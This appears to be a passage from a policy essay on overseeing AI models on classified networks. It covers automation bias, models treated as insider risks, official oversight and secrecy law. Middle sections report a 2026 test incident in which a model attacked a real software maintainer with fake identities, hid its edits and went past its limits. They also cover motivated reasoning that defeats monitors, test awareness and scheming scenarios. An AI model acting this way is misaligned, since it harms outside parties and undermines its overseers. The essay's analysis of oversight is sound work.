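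Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% is probably too high. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or roughly 520. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include almost all those with AI advice, even when the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

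Distrust can be deadly, though. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. Telling users to doubt everything would therefore be a poor remedy.

The bigger difficulty is applying the experiment to an analyst reading a summary. Participants could check the aircraft against a guide in seconds, and they received a one-word verdict, whereas the analyst reads a page of fluent text from a language model. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, when people fail to act because a system didn't alert them. These may be common with summaries, since an analyst who reads only the summary can't tell when it has left out the most important report.

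The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment that comes closer to this kind of work, though its participants were not national security staff. In it, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. People were less likely to correct the wrong ones when this took extra effort or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Rereading forty intercepted messages to check a summary takes a lot of extra effort, and people ask for summaries mainly to avoid it. Neither experiment tested cleared analysts using a language model on their own material, so how often they miss its errors is still unknown.

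Better models may make the problem worse in one respect. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This may be because checking a very accurate system rarely turns up an error. Suppose an analyst checks ten of a model's claims each week. If 1 claim in 20 is wrong, the analyst finds an error every two weeks on average and has good reason to keep checking. If 1 in 500 is wrong, the analyst finds about one a year and may reasonably stop checking, so most of the remaining errors would go unreported. The agency would still be better off with the more accurate model, unless it trusted the model with more dangerous work because of that accuracy.

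### Models as insiders

A careful analyst who rereads the messages can catch a statement attributed to the wrong speaker. Checking the answer is less likely to reveal something else the model did along the way. This is part of the reason Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to treat models like cleared employees. In their June 2026 memo, they call such a model an insider risk, the category agencies use for spies, leakers and careless employees.

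The government defines an insider as someone with authorised access, and insider risk as the threat that this person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. Models on secret networks now have authorised access. Because the definition includes unwitting harm, the argument for treating them as insider risks doesn't depend on their having hidden goals.

Agencies have a system to deal with this for employees. They judge applicants for access against common guidelines, keep vetting them afterwards, and monitor what users do on classified networks. But most of the policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so they may not require anyone to do the same for a model. Pistillo and colleagues want agencies to monitor models continuously, block harmful actions promptly, and limit the damage a model can do even if it gets past the monitoring. They also want agencies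 to define in advance which behaviour would lead to a model losing its access.

The gap is smaller than the wording of the policies suggests. The Pentagon's tests before approval already resemble a background check, and the monitoring of classified networks may record what a model does through a user's account, though it might also lead investigators to blame the user. There seems to be no rule requiring anyone to keep vetting the model after approval. The limited monitor in Claude Gov doesn't fill this gap because it scores prompts, which is mainly a check on the people typing them.

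Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risks from models and from people "functionally indistinguishable". One of their examples is Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who gave counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state and went undetected for decades. Hanssen was one person in one job, while hundreds of offices may use the same model, so a fault in it could appear in all of them. But investigators can put a model through the same situation a thousand times to see what it does, which they can't do with a suspected spy.

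As evidence that models can behave this way, Pistillo and colleagues cite research in which models blackmailed people and showed several of the behaviours that Apollo wants agencies to test for, such as sabotage. The sources include Anthropic's 2025 work on what it calls agentic misalignment and a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues. But the memo doesn't give rates for these behaviours, which an agency would need before deciding how much to spend on prevention. The best recent figures come from an incident in Britain and the experiments that followed it.

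### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack. Each had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute gave the models internet access, which was then its standard practice, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

In 10 of 122 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created several fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code,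 and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. UK AISI concluded that it acted this way to complete a hard task. In several runs, the instructions made the task harder by wrongly implying that no permitted solution existed. But the model also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. That rate isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would repeat the behavior, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

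In this incident, the unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the people running the test did not learn of it until 28 July, when the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. The testers then found the malicious code quickly, and the institute shut everything down within an hour of the alert. The model had tried to deceive the maintainer, but the testers could read what it was doing. They missed it for up to three days because nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

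The isolation of a classified network would keep a model from attacking a public software project, which is a substantial protection. But it would also leave no outside maintainer to refuse the code and no website company to ask questions. An intrusion would affect people in other government offices, who might mistake it for a software fault or an authorised test.

Suppose an officer asks an agent to find weaknesses in a supply unit's network. The agent gets stuck, breaks into a neighbouring unit's server, and uses a password it finds there to finish the job. Its report lists real weaknesses in the right network. The officer confirms them and concludes that the agent did well.

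### Would asking the model help?

The officer could ask the agent whether breaking into the other server would be acceptable. In a similar test, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the institute recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They used the kind of written summary a model keeps to track a long task, and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator with no internet access produced the responses to the model's actions, so nobody was at risk.

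After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when the researchers asked about the attack separately, saying that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when they let it carry on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued in situations where they said the attack would do harm, though for some of them the gap between what they said and what they did depended on how the researchers phrased the question.

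A user can't rely on a model's answers about what it should do to predict what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They had no access to the details of the training, so this is a hypothesis.

Reading the model's written reasoning might help more, but it isn't a dependable check either. When the models attacked, they considered possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real.

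Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and warn that it makes misbehaviour harder for monitors to catch. It also makes it harder to tell plausible errors from concealed failures. A user who read the reasoning would find an explanation of why the action was allowed, even if the model had not set out to deceive anyone.

### Do newer models behave better?

Defenders of classified use can reasonably reply that most of these results come from scenarios researchers built to elicit misbehavior, and that developers have since improved their models. The July incident is a partial exception because the targets were real, but the institute had removed safeguards that most users would have.

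To find out whether the behaviour was a one-off, the institute's researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and tested eight models on them. In each challenge, the model had a permitted target and a record of failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs. An older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, did so in 8%, and three later ones did so in 1% or less.

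By contrast, the rate rose across OpenAI's models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. This matters for the Pentagon, which has been replacing Claude partly with ChatGPT, although nobody has published which ChatGPT models run on its classified networks. GPT-5.5's 0% rate is also only limited reassurance, because the main reason it gave in its reasoning for not attacking was usually a practical obstacle that a more capable model might have overcome.

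Both trends are hard to interpret because models can often tell that they are in a test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that the challenge might be an alignment test. The later Anthropic models did so much more often, and may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might behave better when it thinks the target is real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person in July while stating that the person was simulated.

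An agency choosing a model can conclude only a little from these figures. They cover hacking tasks, and UK AISI describes tests for misalignment as being at an early stage, because it is much harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than whether it is able to. The results are most relevant to agencies that use models for hacking. Some NSA analysts used Mythos 5 until June, and an agency that wanted it for offensive work would presumably want the filters off, as the institute did. For an office that uses a model to summarise documents, wrong names and missing reports are probably a much bigger problem than fake identities.

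### What the lack of known incidents shows

The defenders can add that no comparable event on a classified network is publicly known. Mythos reportedly broke into classified systems during the NSA's work, but an American official described that as an authorised test. They can argue that if models regularly attacked the networks they worked on, surely someone would have said so by now.

The absence of public reports is reassuring only to the extent that the public would hear of a serious incident. Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that a model has taken a serious unauthorised action on a classified network at 20%. If the public would hear of such an event 90% of the time, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to about 2%. But if users would notice only half of such events, and officials would disclose one in ten of those, the public would hear of an event only 5% of the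 time, and the estimate should fall only to about 19%. These figures are invented, but if noticing and disclosure are similarly rare, the absence of reports is very weak evidence that no such event has happened.

The absence of reports isn't evidence of a cover-up either. Secrecy would hide an incident, but there would be secrecy even if nothing had happened. The absence of reports is still very slightly more likely if there was no incident, so it can't be a reason to believe that one occurred.

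An organisation can easily overlook an incident even when it is trying to find one. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material for the evaluation organisation METR, it noticed transcripts that the scan had missed, including a fourth incident from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic took about seven months to learn of the January incident even though it could read all these records, whereas it cannot read what users type into Claude Gov.

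In all four cases the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Armed forces run exercises constantly, and someone could make the same mistake on a classified network by connecting a model in a war game to a live system. The model might attack the system because it was following its instructions, and the players might think its success was part of the game.

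Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A search like this is much stronger evidence than an absence of news. An agency could search its own records of a model's work in the same way and publish the number of incidents without revealing any prompts.

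## Whether official oversight finds and corrects failures

No published rule requires an agency to search its records for AI incidents and report how many it finds. But inspectors general, auditors and members of Congress all have some right to examine classified work that journalists can't see. If they find the failures that users miss or don't report, and can get them corrected, secrecy does much less harm than Sullivan fears.

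### The 2024 rules

In October 2024 President Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set the detailed rules for AI in "national security systems". This is the legal term for government computer systems that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information.

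The framework banned a few uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. For uses it called high-impact, agencies had to:

- assess the risks and record how they would measure and limit the AI's errors
- test the system in realistic conditions, and not use it if it performed badly
- get an evaluation, where practicable, from someone who had not helped develop it
- train operators in its likely failures and guard against over-reliance
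- keep monitoring and testing it after approval
- give staff a protected way to report unsafe or anomalous uses

Each agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices for up to a year at a time, and departments had to publish the number of waivers. Agencies also had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses.

These rules might not have applied to the analyst with forty intercepted messages. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create serious risks, or if AI was the sole means of producing a finished intelligence report. An analyst who edits an AI summary could reasonably say that neither description fits. The agency would then have been encouraged but not required to follow the safeguards, even if the summary later reached a commander.

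The framework was also weak on recording errors. It required a process for reporting misuse, which usually means a person using AI wrongly, but it listed documenting "AI incidents, and lessons learned" only as a task that agencies should consider giving their oversight officials. It did not require anyone to tell the developer about a fault, so an analyst who deleted a source the model had invented and said nothing would not have broken any rule.

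Agencies had 180 days to start following the safeguards. That deadline fell in April 2025, three months after President Trump returned to office. The number of agencies that complied is not public.

### What replaced them

Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The framework was written to carry out Biden's memorandum, so it was almost certainly withdrawn too. Under the new memorandum, agencies must still test AI systems and make sure they are reliable and controllable. It defines "controllability" as including the ability to monitor and correct a system's results, but leaves the details to later documents.

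The most important of these is a policy for AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements". It was due within 90 days, by 3 September, along with a classified annex. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, though agencies may be following an unpublished one.

All federal use of AI used to fall under either the 2024 framework or the civilian guidance that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for federal agencies. Withdrawing the framework left a gap that only the new policy can fill. Until it does, classified use depends on each agency's own policies and on older rules, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

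The new memorandum also defines "AI incident response" to cover detecting, analysing and repairing malfunctions, including unintentional ones. But the public text does not use the term again or order any agency to do this work. The classified annex may contain such an order.

*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* includes differing readings of the memorandum by two former officials. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Under Biden's approach, frontier models went to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. Trump's brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes it a condition of contracts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible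 AI. The privacy group EPIC was harsher, accusing the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

Horowitz is probably right about the stated aims. But finding failures depends more on the details than on the aims, and most of the details are missing. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for lawful use, but Hegseth's strategy also pushes them to adopt AI quickly, which gives them a reason not to look too hard for the AI's mistakes.

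The committee that must help write the new policy is not very independent of the White House either. A National Security Council staff member chairs it, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

### Exemptions in American and European law

OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before use and monitor it afterwards, but it does not apply to national security systems. It may still cover some of GenAI.mil, because the legal definition of a national security system excludes routine administration, such as payroll and personnel work, unless the information is classified.

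The guidance also requires agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, but exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) used these inventories to report that generative AI uses at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. Nobody outside government can make that count for the intelligence agencies. A full inventory would give auditors a starting point, although it would list uses and not errors.

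The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If a defence ministry also lets its hospitals use a system for civilian patients, the Act applies to that use. The exclusion covers systems, but some of the Act's duties fall on developers of general-purpose models, and developers of the most capable ones must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Mistral, for example, would still have duties for a model it sells to the public, even if the French army also used it. It is much less clear that Mistral would have to report a failure that happened only on an army network, or that it would hear of one.

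### How secrecy law limits disclosure

The 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information in order to hide an error or avoid embarrassment. This rule does little in the case of the forty messages. Describing the mistake might reveal whose conversations the agency can intercept, which would give officials a good reason to keep it secret, whatever their motives.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts properly classified information, records that other laws protect, and companies' confidential business information. An agency might use the last exemption to withhold what a supplier told it about a model's faults, even if none of it was classified. Requesters can sue, though judges usually defer to agencies about what needs to stay secret.

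In court, the government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which Sullivan lists among the doctrines that shield military technology from scrutiny. The Supreme Court set out the modern privilege in 1953, in a case about an Air Force bomber that crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued, the government refused to hand over the accident report, and the Court upheld the refusal without reading it. When the report became public decades later, the families said it described poor maintenance and contained no real secrets. An appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, partly because the report could be read as revealing how the aircraft worked. The secrecy may have been justified, but it kept evidence about the cause of the crash from the widows.

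### What each overseer can see and order

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can make an agency do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Most records of their own agency, including classified ones. The Secretary of Defense can block some inquiries on security grounds, but must tell Congress | Nothing directly. They recommend changes and report to Congress |
| GAO | Most Pentagon programmes. Intelligence agencies have long resisted its reviews | Nothing directly. It recommends changes |
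| Congressional committees | Whatever agencies tell them, and whatever they can obtain by subpoena | Change the law or withhold money, if Congress agrees |
| The Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Models that developers share voluntarily | Nothing |

None of these oversight bodies appears to have published a finding in 2025 or 2026 on how often generative AI makes mistakes in defence or intelligence work. GAO's review of the Pentagon's weapons testing office comes closest, but it covered staff and procedures. Classified reviews may exist. An inspector general could, for instance, sample 500 AI-generated summaries from one command and compare them with the original reports. The agency would learn more from that than from all the praise that reached Anthropic.

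Inspectors general are best placed to find and correct failures, because they work inside the agency but do not run its programmes. Their independence weakened in January 2025, when Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

The intelligence committees have a legal right to hear about any "significant" intelligence failure. But someone in the agency first has to decide that a failure is significant and then trace it to a model rather than to the analyst who signed the report. Committee members also hear about technical results second-hand, which is how Senator Warner and a US official came to disagree over what Mythos had done at the NSA.

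A cleared employee or contractor can get a complaint to Congress even if their agency is reluctant to act. Under a 1998 law, they can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. This process would suit an analyst whose superiors keep using a model they know is unreliable. It is far too elaborate for reporting that a model invented one report number, and an analyst who has seen only one such error has no way of knowing whether other offices have seen hundreds.

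A routine reporting system would handle small errors better. A draft from a House Armed Services subcommittee would create one for the Pentagon, which would collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities and protect the people who disclose them. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, the law firm Wiley calls the proposal a major step.

### The Commerce Department's testing centre

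The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was the closest thing the American government had to a public tester of frontier models. It has since been renamed, and NIST's page about it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads *unclassified* evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also works on testing methods with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. This role does not give it the records of a model's work on a secret network.

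The centre has also lost much of its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in May the centre reached agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department then removed the details from its website without explanation. In June officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

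The pause may not have covered everything, since the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. Even so, a Republican senator thought the loss serious enough to write to the White House at the end of June (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes the centre as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reports that it has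 stopped publishing research. Its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, by Transformer's count.

A White House official blamed coordination problems, which is a reasonable argument for bringing the centre closer to the White House, and officials may still share its results with agencies in private. But agencies can weigh a supplier's claims better with tests from someone who has no stake in the adoption programme, and other experts can find mistakes in a test only if they can read it. The UK AI Security Institute published its account of the July hacking incident, including its own failure to watch the runs. No comparable account of a model in classified use is available from an American agency.

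### The secret framework of August 2026

Trump signed the executive order behind the pause on 2 June. It set up what Breaking Defense (2026) described as a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. The NSA decides which models qualify. Access can last up to 30 days before release, and selected private companies may get it too.

The White House finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order had called for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies at a meeting on 4 August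 to go over the text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

Parts of the process are classified, including the tests of cyber abilities and the threshold for covering a model. A good argument for this is that a developer who knew the test could train a model to pass it. The framework itself is not classified, but a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

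Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and said the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A critic quoted in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) argued on legal grounds that final agency decisions like this one are "textbook public records". Members of Congress criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

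For classified use, the framework's scope matters more than whether it is public. Its reported provisions all concern models before release. If officials find a fault in those 30 days, they could usefully warn an agency that is about to install the model. But no reported provision covers a fault that an analyst discovers six months later.

It also leaves out some models that agencies might use. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the August text covered only closed models and did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Defense Llama began as an open model, so a successor built the same way could reach military planners without going through this process. The NSA, which decides which models need review, has the expertise to do so, but it has also been an eager user of Mythos and isn't an outside check on its own use.

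### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

No official review of a frontier model in classified use is public, so older military failures are the best available evidence of whether the armed forces correct their own mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq, the American air-defence system Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot can classify incoming objects and fire at them largely by itself while a crew supervises.

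On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing its two crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Between these incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

A British board of inquiry published its findings on the Tornado in 2004. Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The board found several causes:

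- The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad.
- The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed.
- The battery lacked the communications links that would have let it check with other units.
- The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not prepared them to question the system.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and released a summary in January 2005. It also found weaknesses in identification and communications, and criticised a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. The Army changed Patriot's software, communications and training.

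Official reviewers found the causes, and the public learned the main ones. It helped the reviewers that everyone knew at once something had gone wrong, because the aircraft did not return, and that an ally wanted to know why.

The board also reported in its summary that users had seen Patriot struggle to tell friend from enemy in many training exercises before the war, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Cleared officials could read this feedback, but it did not lead to a sufficient correction until three people had died. The armed forces did not prevent a similar mistake ten days after the first two deaths, though ten days is very little time in the middle of an invasion.

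### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans at Kabul airport. The drone's operators had followed the car for about eight hours and believed it was carrying explosives for another attack. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

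The Pentagon soon accepted that civilians might have died but defended the choice of target. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". On 10 September the New York Times published an investigation based on security-camera footage and interviews. It showed Ahmadi doing his ordinary work that day and suggested that the supposed explosives were containers of water. A week later General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, called the strike a tragic mistake.

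The military was also investigating, and McKenzie said it had used some of the newspaper's work. It might have reached the same conclusion later even without the reporting, but it is harder to say whether officials would then have announced it.

In 2023, the Times reported on records it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. They show that military analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead. This was fast and accurate user feedback about the deaths. It did not by itself show that the car was the wrong target, but it was a strong reason to check before defending the strike in public. The lawsuit also shows that disclosure law can bring out records of a secret operation, at least when a large newspaper has lawyers to pursue them and can wait more than a year.

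The Air Force's inspector general reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that nobody had broken the law. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found that video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch. He recommended having someone present to challenge the strike team's assumptions. In December the Pentagon said it would punish no one. In August 2022 it announced a broader plan to reduce civilian harm, with a new centre to study past incidents. According to press reports, the Pentagon moved to close the offices responsible for that plan in 2025.

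### How far the two cases reach

Neither case involved a language model. Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, and in Kabul people misinterpreted video footage. The cases are therefore evidence of how military institutions treat their mistakes, not of how often Claude or ChatGPT makes them.

Official reviewers can find the causes of a failure without journalists, as they did with Patriot. But they can also have accurate information about a mistake while their leaders keep defending the decision, as happened after Kabul.

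Who died may explain the difference. The armed forces lost their own people and an ally's in 2003, whereas the victims in 2021 were an Afghan family, which fits Sullivan's argument that militaries correct less when others bear the harm. But a missing friendly aircraft is also much harder to explain away than a burnt-out car, and one case of each kind is too few to show which difference mattered more.

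Both cases were also easier for official reviewers than the failures that matter most here. Each left wreckage at a known place and time, and in Kabul reporters could interview survivors. If a model attributes a threat to the wrong speaker, and a commander therefore watches the wrong person for a month, there may be no wreckage and no complaint. Reviewers will probably do worse with such failures than they did with these two cases.

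The two cases are also not a fair sample, because a failure that neither officials nor reporters noticed could not have been chosen. To estimate how often official review succeeds, someone would have to re-examine randomly chosen operations, including ones that seemed successful. An inspector general with access to the records could do that now for AI summaries, at far less cost than reinvestigating air strikes.

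## How classified use compares with use inside an AI company

AI companies also use models where the public cannot see them fail. They usually use a new model internally before releasing it, and OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of this practice. Almost all of its authors work at Apollo Research. The paper defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", whether for a few months or for as long as anyone uses it.

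They give several reasons to worry about it:

- A company may test a model less thoroughly before its own staff use it than before release, and discover a dangerous ability only when something goes wrong.
- Staff may use versions without the usual safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request.
- The company has less reason to invest in safety, because mistakes in its own offices do less harm to its reputation with customers.
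- The model may be able to read and change the company's code, including the code that trains its successor or monitors the model itself.
- Nobody outside can check any of this.

Stix and colleagues admit part of their account is speculative because companies had published little. In their worst cases, a scheming model takes over much of a company's AI research, or a small group uses a secret model to gain power.

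Two of these reasons also apply to classified use. Outsiders can't check a secret network, and Claude Gov refuses fewer requests and has weaker monitoring than the commercial version. The other reasons apply less well. The Pentagon tests models before approving them and, as a paying customer, can switch to another supplier. A model on a secret network also can't normally reach the code that trains its successor, although it may have access to intelligence or weapons systems that no AI company has.

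### Why an agency's use is not internal deployment

An intelligence agency is a separate organisation from the company that made its model, so the agency's use falls outside Apollo's definition of internal deployment, even if the public never hears of the model. Stix and colleagues based the definition on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which counts both supplying a model to private customers and releasing it to everyone as external deployment. The distinction depends on who may use a model and gives little indication of who can see it fail.

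Some cases fall near the line between internal and government use. Stix and colleagues list "government partners" among the groups that might get privileged access to a company's internal model. If officials spend two weeks testing an unreleased model for its developer, that use is arguably still internal. The NSA's testers, by contrast, were using Mythos for the agency's own work. Stix and colleagues also mention that AI companies might one day merge with a government project. An analyst's use of the model would then become internal deployment, without any change in what the analyst or the public could see.

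*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition of internal use. It includes any model that a developer uses for sensitive tasks such as AI research or safety testing, even if customers have it too, so one model can be in internal and classified use at the same time.

| | Public release | Use inside the developer | Classified use |
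|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the logs | Usually the developer | The developer | The agency, and perhaps a contractor |
| Who can retrain or withdraw the model | The developer can do both, unless anyone can download it | The developer can do both | The developer can retrain it, but the agency decides whether to withdraw or replace it |
| Number and variety of users | Very many, with every kind of task | The company's staff, largely on coding and research | Number unpublished; many kinds of government work |
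| Users' knowledge of AI | Mostly low | Mostly high | Mixed, but users know their own subjects |
| Access to ground truth | Varies by task | Often good for code, poorer for research | Often poor |
| Outside disclosure | Anyone can publish a failure | Company reports and leaks | Official statements, court records and leaks |
| Legal duties | California requires a public report at release | California requires confidential summaries of serious risks | Some of the release duties, with large exceptions, plus government rules that may be secret |
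| Incentives to report | Users want better answers, and journalists want stories | Staff want a better model, but the company may fear bad publicity | Users want tools that work, but reporting is laborious and may bring no quick fix |

### Why a developer may learn more from its own staff

If an engineer at an AI company notices that a model has reported running a test it never ran, the company can search its logs for similar cases, stop using the model the same day, and use what it finds to train a better one. Anthropic would need the department's help even to learn that Claude Gov had made such a mistake.

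An AI company may hold logs of its internal use without reviewing them all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has extended its offline monitoring, which reviews a model's work afterwards, to most other staff use of its frontier agents. Its earlier coverage must therefore have had substantial gaps. Charnock and colleagues report that an outside researcher, David Rein of METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities.

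A company can also overlook a fault in its own systems for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. For eleven months, filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated some 133 million exchanges. The fault was a missing safeguard, not a mistake by a model, but it lasted for months even though Anthropic controlled the system.

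The company's staff have other advantages. They know that models invent citations and sometimes claim to have finished work they haven't done. Much of what they ask for is code, which they can check by running it. Research is harder to check. If a model designs an experiment and concludes that a new safety method works, the staff may be no better able than an intelligence analyst to tell whether the model is right.

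### Why agencies' users may notice other failures

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, said that national security agencies were using Claude extensively for "mission-critical applications", including intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation. He wrote this during the contract dispute, when he had good reason to stress Claude's usefulness. But even a small amount of such work would be very different from what Anthropic's own staff use Claude for. The company's February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 lists coding and generating data as the main internal uses, along with other agent tasks.

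Anthropic's programmers probably never ask Claude to reconcile two informants' accounts of the same meeting. Analysts might ask it to do this every day, and might know from experience that one informant confuses two villages with similar names. They could therefore notice a mistake that nobody at Anthropic would recognise.

The evidence that classified use is more varied than use inside an AI company is stronger than the evidence that there is more of it. Agencies probably have more users than any one specialist AI company has employees, though nobody has published a figure for the classified networks. But a few thousand engineers running agents all day could generate more sessions than many thousands of analysts who occasionally ask for a summary.

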